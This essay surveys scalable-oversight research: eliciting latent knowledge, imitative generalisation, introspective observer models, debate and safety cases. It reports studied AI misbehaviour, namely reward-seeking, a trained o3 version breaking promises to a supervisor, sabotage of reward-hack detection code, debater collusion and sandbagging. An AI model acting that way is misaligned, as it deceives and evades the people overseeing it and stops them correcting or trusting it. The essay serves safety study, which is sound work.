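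Asking more people doesn't remove an error they share. If three economists forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%, they disagree by the same amounts whether the true figure is 2.1% or 4.1%. Li and Cai proved a general version of this for students that learn in a linear way. In one of their examples, two supervisors give the same labels in two possible worlds, the student learns the same thing in both, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which world it is in. Yet the student's squared error is 1 higher than the first supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

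People can use correct labels to choose between supervisors, and the number of labels they need depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. This is encouraging for problems where people can establish a few answers with a lot of work, such as by running a long experiment. It doesn't help if they can't establish any.

The test on common misconceptions is some evidence against the objection, because the label search found mostly true answers to questions on which popular belief is often wrong. However, people have debunked these misconceptions in writing, so the model could have learned the corrections from them. In the test of which chatbot answer was better, four people chose the "correct" label by majority vote, so a wrong answer that persuaded most of them would count as right.

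The question in the blog experiment has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the model clearly outperformed people at it. But many writers mention whether they are men or women, so ordinary text contains plenty of examples for a model to learn from. Burns and colleagues expected it to be harder to bring out abilities that no one demonstrates in a model's training data, such as those it acquires through reinforcement learning. Their picture experiment is a small step towards testing this, because the student had learned from images without their labels. But people can name what is in a picture, whereas their labels for a problem beyond human ability might be wrong in ways that the student has already learned to predict.

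## Can people inspect what an AI has learned instead of checking its answers?

A model trained on people's labels may learn to repeat their mistakes even when it has the information to answer correctly, so some researchers have looked for ways to extract that information directly. People could then use it to answer the hard questions themselves, or train a model to report it.

### Letting people choose the rule

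In 2020 Christiano proposed learning the prior, a way to put what a machine can learn from a large dataset into a form people can use. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

Some workers know what a dog is but can't identify the breeds. They have a set of labelled photos, $D$, and need labels for a second set, $D'$. Every husky in $D$ is standing on snow, but some of those in $D'$ are on grass. A network trained on $D$ could learn either that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photo with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit $D$, so ordinary training may produce the white-pixel rule, which fails when the husky is on grass. A person who had never seen a husky would still find that rule absurd.

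Imitative generalisation makes use of this judgement. It searches for the written instructions $z$ that maximise

$$\ln P(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ln P(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $P(z)$, the prior, is how likely a person thinks the instructions are to be right before seeing the data. $P(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability the person gives to label $y$ for photo $x$, assuming the instructions are right. Suppose the sum over the photos is −50 under either rule, and people give the wolf rule a prior of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule a prior of 1 in 100,000. Adding the log of each prior gives totals of −54.6 for the wolf rule and −61.5 for the white-pixel rule, so the search keeps the wolf rule.

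A strange rule can still score higher if it predicts the data better. Each photo on which it raises the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$ to its score, so twelve such photos would outweigh the difference in priors.

People can't judge every candidate $z$ on every photo, so one model learns to predict their priors and another learns to predict their labels. After the search, people use the winning instructions to label a random sample of $D'$, and a final model learns from that sample to label the rest as they would. The final model only labels photos like the ones it trained on, so people, rather than the network, generalize from snow to grass.

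In the dog example, the workers could work out the pattern by studying the labelled photos. Barnes expects the method to matter when the data are too complicated for people to do this. In forecasting, for example, $z$ might contain the assumptions and estimates that best account for past events. $z$ scores well only if people who rely on it predict the data, whereas a model asked to explain its predictions can give a pleasing explanation that has nothing to do with how it made them.

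### Words or an annotated network

Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", partly because nobody knows what form $z$ should take. Text is hard to search because it can't be changed through small numerical adjustments like those used to train a network. The text may also be far too long to read, although amplification or debate could help people find the parts relevant to a question.

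The biggest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photos from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges by calculating with the pixel values. It is even less clear what instructions would let a person predict how a protein folds.

Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. If neuron 327 is labelled as a dog-ear detector, the blind person can check whether it is active without knowing how it works. The notes could be wrong. For example, a network with its snow detector labelled "husky" would fit $D$ perfectly. People could give that $z$ a low prior, but only if they understood the network well enough to see from its connections that the "husky" detector responds to snow and not to ears, tail or coat.

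*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment in which Christiano, about a year after his proposal, adopted a similar view. He had imagined $z$ as much bigger than a neural network, but now thought it would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces.

One reason to want this is accuracy, since the final model imitates people using $z$ and so loses whatever $z$ can't convey to them. Someone who has seen thousands of dogs may recognise breeds better than someone following a good description, and a network trained directly on the labels can also learn what the description leaves out. Developers might then have to choose between knowledge they can read and a model that performs better.

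### How likely is a whole library?

A person needs only a small part of $z$ to label one photo, but has to judge all of $z$ at once to give the prior. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving doubts that this judgement can be built from smaller ones.

Suppose $z$ contains four sentences that describe a husky as a large, wolf-like dog in slightly different words, and each is 90% likely to be true. The chance that all four are true is also about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding an unrelated sentence that is also 90% likely, such as "tomatoes are red," lowers the chance that all of them are true to about $0.9^2=81\%$.

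If a thousand sentences are each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true could range from 99%, if they all paraphrase one another, to $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, if they are independent. Sorting the sentences into groups may not work, because a neural network can produce a long series of sentences that gradually changes topic from huskies to tomatoes, with no obvious place to divide it.

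Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that debate could handle this. If Alice claims that $z$ has a probability of $10^{-30}$, she has to split that figure between the two halves of $z$, giving perhaps $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half if the first is true. Bob picks the figure he disputes, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single sentence. Irving objected that the judge must then decide how likely that sentence is given everything else in $z$, which is more than a person can take in. The debate works only if judgements about a few sentences at a time determine the probability of the whole.

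Correct probabilities for every pair of statements don't always show that all the statements can be true together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* demonstrates this with a four-sided die. The statements "the result is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with the same probability, since a 1 makes them all true. If the last statement is instead "it is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three can't all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore quote the correct figures for every pair to defend an impossible $z$.

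Shah expected more capable AIs to find more arguments that exploit such gaps. Irving answered that the gaps needn't grow with the AI's intelligence. In numerically stable computer calculations, rounding errors stay within a known limit, and even a highly intelligent AI couldn't find inputs that exceed it. But somebody would first have to establish a similar limit for judgements of plausibility, and Irving wasn't sure the scheme would work at all.

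If it did, it would catch inconsistencies between debates, which ordinary debate misses. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI could argue for stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. A prior on the whole of $z$ would count against holding both views. Hubinger suggested a more modest remedy, letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question.

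### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues look for a way to train a model to report what it has learned rather than what a person would believe. In their example, the AI described earlier, which picks the actions that lead to the best-looking camera footage, guards a diamond in a vault full of automatic defences. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a convincing fake.

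The part that forecasts the footage, called the predictor, can do so correctly for this plan only if its internal activity includes the information that a fake will be on the pedestal. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read that activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

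Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. In the training cases, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favor either. Their answers differ when a fake makes the footage misleading, which is when the developers need the truth. Any mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

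None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is more natural to learn. The label search described earlier is also mildly encouraging, since it found mostly true answers to questions about common misconceptions. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal if they can describe a coherent way it could fail, however unlikely.

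### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator knows which one they used, while an observer may never consider it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses would get them right, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows.

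AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but ordinary training may discover things far more efficiently than any process that has to explain each discovery to people. Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching directly for the most predictive knowledge people can use. Christiano and colleagues think it could fail too, because the best such knowledge, $z$, might describe the vault in terms that don't include the concept of a diamond. People could then use $z$ to predict the footage perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there.

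Developers could also penalise features that only the wrong reporter is likely to have. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the vault, so penalising complexity might favour the translator. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, so translating from a very large and alien predictor could eventually be more complex than simulating a human. Penalising computing time has a similar problem, but it looks more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

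A cleverer proposal penalizes reporters for using the predictor's later results, on the grounds that the predictor must work out what happens to the diamond before what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter can therefore finish sooner by answering "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

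The Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, held a competition for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. However, it can also reward a reporter whose answers differ but aren't true.

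*ELK Proposal* would make the predictor do some of its thinking through a simulated human mind, so that it has to express what it has learned in human terms to predict well. Hubinger found that this could fail if the predictor showed the simulated person footage from imaginary extra cameras. The footage would be informative in training, but a good enough trick could fool the imaginary cameras too. The proposal's author thought it 90% likely that every simple design has a counterexample.

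### Using the knowledge without running the model

In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge to make decisions themselves instead of relying on the model's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, credits the idea to Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks. The model never acts, so it has no opportunity to carry out a harmful plan, and people can examine what it has learned before they use it.

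OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, is a small existing example of microscope AI. According to Barnes, the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. Microscope AI is similar to imitative generalisation, but it trains a network first and then looks for a readable version of its knowledge, while imitative generalisation searches among readable versions from the start.

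Hubinger's version also requires the tools to confirm that the model only predicts and doesn't search for ways to achieve a goal. That distinction may be hard to define, let alone check. A good model of the world should be able to predict a skilled chess player's next move, and it may have to search for good moves to do so.

His largest doubt is about how useful microscope AI would be. It can't control a robot's fingers or make thousands of small decisions that would be too expensive for people to make. It suits a few important decisions, such as those a chief executive makes, where having a person in charge adds little to the cost. It would suit economic policy quite well if people could understand what the model had learned about economies, but understanding what a model has learned about dog breeds is weak evidence that they could.

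### Training models to answer questions about models

Recent work trains models to accurately answer questions that people ask in ordinary language. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares several versions of this approach. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, but they tend to make things up. Other researchers have trained assistants to confess to misbehaviour or to be more honest in general.

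*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. The observer is a separate role in the conversation, like the user or the assistant. It runs on the same network as the assistant, so it has access to the assistant's internal activity, but training rewards it only for accuracy about the assistant.

The researchers got the correct answers by running the assistant. For some questions, they sampled five of its responses to a prompt and had the observer, given only the prompt, predict what the responses had in common. For others, they secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and had the observer identify the trait from the response. In a later stage, the observer reasoned about how a change to the prompt would alter the assistant's behaviour and gave a probability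 $p$. If the behaviour appeared in a share $q$ of the samples, the observer's penalty was $(p-q)^2$. For a behaviour that appears 70% of the time, the penalty is zero for a prediction of 70% and 0.09 for a prediction of 100%.

They then tested whether the observer could spot kinds of bad behaviour it had not trained on, such as flattery, lies told under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

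| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant, with no separate observer | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

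In one case, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer identified it as false. In the last row, larger models trained on the same data did much worse, which suggests that sharing a network with the assistant helps the observer. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming, though it is unclear why. Asking the new assistant directly scored 0.892.

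The results are less impressive when the observer reasons before answering, with a score of 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model. The researchers mostly blame the answer format, since a stated percentage carries less information than the probabilities inside the model. They tested only one assistant, with its reasoning turned off, and had just 40 examples of cheating on code.

For problems beyond human ability, the bigger limitation is that the observer was trained and tested on reporting the assistant's behaviour, which researchers can check by running the assistant again. For instance, they counted an answer as a lie if it changed when the assistant came under pressure, so a false answer that stayed the same would not be counted. The researchers also acknowledge that the observer may just be good at predicting outputs rather than directly translating what the assistant knows.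 They advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. For now, the observer is therefore a way to monitor a model, not a training signal.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a much larger plan by the research organisation Transluce. It would train one model on a huge number of experiments on another, so that it could answer almost any well-defined question about the other model's behaviour. Each question is turned into a short computer program. For example, a program can test whether a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly when it is being tested, by giving it the same tasks with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL". A third model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The overseeing model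 learns to predict the output of such programs.

Steinhardt argues that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program always gives the true output. That is correct, but a program that measures poorly can still give a misleading output. In the sandbagging example, the program relies on the third model's ratings. If the task were to design an economic policy, that model might be no better than a person at telling a brilliant answer from a mediocre one, and the program would find no gap even if the first model was holding back a lot.

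## Would an AI trained in these ways pursue what it was rewarded for?

Most of the methods described so far aim to give an AI a more accurate reward. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, an AI could learn the wrong goal, because training responds to what a model does, and the same behaviour can serve more than one goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, and kept running right when researchers put the coin somewhere else. The reward was accurate, but running right and collecting the coin had earned the same score during training.

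A language model that learns to write working programs could likewise end up trying to help the user, or trying to satisfy whatever process scores its work, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is different because it requires an error in the reward. A reward-seeker exploits such errors when it finds them and otherwise behaves well.

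Developers could fix the coin problem by moving the coin around during training, since always running to the right would then lose reward. Reward-seeking has no equivalent fix. Whenever the grader gives the highest score to the correct behaviour, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the scoring also behaves correctly, so training doesn't change its goal. Making the reward more accurate therefore makes a reward-seeker harder to distinguish from a model that pursues the intended goal.

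The model's goal doesn't matter when people can check its answer completely. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whatever the model was trying to do. But people can't fully check an economic policy, so they would have to rely partly on the model having tried to find a good policy and not just one that would score well.

### Four tests for a training method

In 2020, Hubinger compared eleven proposals using four tests. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really tried to achieve its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model with that objective or one with some other goal. The program that ran right passes the outer test and fails the inner one. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do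 the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger includes the last two because a safe method doesn't reduce the danger from other systems if no developer can use it without falling behind, or if it produces a useless system.

For amplification, the outer test is whether HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting one another, would give answers we like. Hubinger is fairly hopeful, since people do all the thinking in the tree and developers can choose and instruct them. For the inner test, he proposes that a person helped by the previous version of the model regularly check the new version for signs of deception. This overseer is at least as capable as anything the model has learned to copy. But the model may find a more compact way to do the same work and become more capable than its overseer, and hiding deception may be easier than finding it. He therefore suggests a simpler check of whether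 the model chooses answers by comparing them with a fixed standard (what the helped person would say) or by their consequences.

He expects amplification to be affordable for tasks that are mainly thinking, but not for fine motor control. Whether amplification would be capable enough depends on whether a tree of people can replace a flash of insight. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this.

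Debate passes the outer test only if honesty is the best way to win, so the judge must not have weaknesses that a dishonest debater can exploit. Even then, a model could learn to pursue winning rather than the truth, and the difference would appear in work that nobody debated. The loss in performance looks manageable so far, since debate worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers in DeepMind's mathematics experiment.

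Reward modelling does well on both competitiveness tests but fails the outer test wherever raters can't recognise a bad answer. It has the same weakness as debate on the inner test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks reward and one that wants to help can score the same, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wanted didn't work well, because models recognised the test. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

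Instead, the researchers trained each model on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one example, the documents described OpenAI's grader as rewarding double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

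The two parties had to disagree because models otherwise assumed they agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply and adopted the style.

Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't, and $R_2$ the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

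$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader and zero if the swap makes no difference.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anybody's preferences. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some other tasks.

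They then tested a more serious choice than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
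|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the measure above, the early version scores 0.75 and the late version 4.2. This means that believing the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version reasoned, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

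The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader wanted honesty is what changed its behaviour. That is reassuring when a good grader is watching, but worrying in any other situation.

This evidence comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks, and it provides little evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, so failing to detect reward-seeking in another model would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward.

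### Why varied training might make it worse

Varied training normally removes narrow habits like running to the right, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. In a training run of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied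 enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

But trying to do what people intend also works across environments, as long as the reward is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would earn the maximum reward, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also try to train good motivations that carry over to new situations. OpenAI researchers trained a model on realistic conversations in fields including health, law and engineering, which tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They found evidence that the traits carried over. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model, using their own data because OpenAI's isn't public. The effect was much weaker on other models, possibly because the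 replication data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

### Cheating that spreads

Inaccurate rewards can affect a model's goals as well as its answers. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

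One explanation is that a model rewarded for something its developers plainly don't want learns that it is the sort of model that defies them. In inoculation prompting, a remedy that fits this explanation, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that cheating no longer counts as defiance. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy partial because it can still leave undesirable behaviour.

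They also measured reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. On short programming problems, swapping the preferences of the grader and another party shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, and the trained version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15 after training. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that behaviour.

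A better judge therefore helps with inner alignment as well as outer alignment. If debate reduces reward hacking, as it did in DeepMind's experiment, it should also remove some of the training that leads to other misbehaviour.

### When both debaters want the same thing

Debate relies on an opponent that tries to expose lies. In DeepMind's experiment, one network played both Alice and Bob. If such a network had a goal of its own, both copies would share it. They could cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the other would do. For example, Alice might write a program with a hidden security hole, and Bob might deliberately lose the debate by criticizing the variable names instead of the hole.

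The network's total reward is the same whoever wins, because Alice gains whatever Bob loses. But training compares Bob's critiques with one another instead of using that total, so if only the critique that reports the hole wins, the update strongly reinforces reporting it. Alice and Bob should then stop colluding.

The danger is that Bob never reports the hole, so all his critiques lose and training has nothing to reinforce. A model that understood its training could deliberately avoid reporting the hole to keep training from reinforcing that behavior. Using unrelated models for the two sides would make it harder for them to cooperate, though models trained on similar data might still share goals.

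The DeepMind debates showed no sign of collusion, since Bob attacked too much rather than too little. This is only mild evidence against collusion, because there is no reason to think the model had a hidden goal to protect.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The paper argues that debate would solve outer alignment if training were guaranteed to explore enough possible moves, the problem of obfuscated arguments were solved, and human judgements were good.

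The exploration guarantee would rule out a Bob who never tries the honest move, but nobody has such a guarantee yet. The protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments work only for robust arguments, and human judges are often wrong. The sketch is therefore mainly a list of what researchers would have to establish.

Its approach to inner alignment is for the developer to keep running debates on samples of the model's work while the model is in use, and to keep training on the results, so that any drift towards dishonesty lowers the reward and training corrects it. This is more modest than trying to discover the model's goals. Suppose the developer runs debates on a random 5% of the AI's answers, and every debate exposes a lie if there is one. If the AI lies in 100 answers, the chance that none of them is debated is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If it lies in only one, that chance is 95%.

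The argument therefore applies only where a few undetected errors would do little harm. Most research might qualify, since other researchers would eventually fail to reproduce a false result. The argument doesn't cover an AI that behaves honestly until a single lie could let it escape human control.

### Does imitation escape the objection?

A model that only learns to predict what people would write has no reward to seek, and Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe rests on a similar point. Experience so far supports them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, says that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from scaling up prediction alone at 5–10%, but has since lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models have continued to behave like predictors rather than agents with their own goals.

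He was most worried about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, to which he gave 20–25%. Success at such tasks usually involves acquiring money and influence, and it favours a model that pursues consistent goals over a long time. Most such goals would give the model a reason for deceptive alignment, and training can't correct the goals of a model that already earns full reward by faking good behaviour.

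The objection mostly doesn't apply to plain imitation, but plain imitation can't solve problems for which people have no solutions to copy. Amplification partly keeps imitation's advantage because the model still learns by imitating, though confirming that nothing else had developed inside it would require the inspection Hubinger proposes. Approving single steps, as in MONA, removes the reward for long-term results and so should weaken the pressure he describes, but it could still produce a model that seeks approval for its own sake.

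### How hard is the remaining problem?

Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned, and says the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to spot because models often write their bad intentions into their reasoning. He doesn't think we can infer much about later models from this, because people can still read and check what current models do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, as saying that researchers are still "on easy mode" for the same reason.

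Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about the harder version at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky says he expects aligning superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, raised his hand high, the signal they had agreed on for strong disagreement.

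Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for AIs that could take over, which the safety case doesn't cover. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superhuman AI would very likely act on goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction. Every experiment on scalable oversight so far has used an AI that couldn't take over, usually on problems with known answers. If a model behaves well because it predicts that a grader is watching, good results in those experiments don't show how it will behave once no grader could stop it, and people may not get a second attempt if it behaves badly then.

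Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, has a good reply if people can avoid relying on a single attempt. The argument for debate requires only an AI that is mostly honest in work where errors can be caught and corrected, even if its goals are imperfect. Such an AI could do much of the research needed to make its successors safe. Hubinger calls this a very good plan but points out that developers have to align the AI doing the research first, which may already involve some of the hard problems.

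He also sees more promise in looking inside models than in judging their behaviour, because a more capable model can act better during a test, but it isn't clear that it can avoid thinking about the test. Some evidence supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

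Christiano, who proposed or helped develop several of the field's methods and recently joined OpenAI's board, is closer to the middle. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he says he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will work out the solution as they rapidly improve.

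Combining approaches would help if they failed for different reasons. If two methods each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 64%. But a model that had learned to seek reward could defeat better graders, debate and step-by-step approval in the same way, so the chance might be little better than 40%. Developers may also have little time to find out, because the few model generations for which better graders are enough could pass quickly. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.
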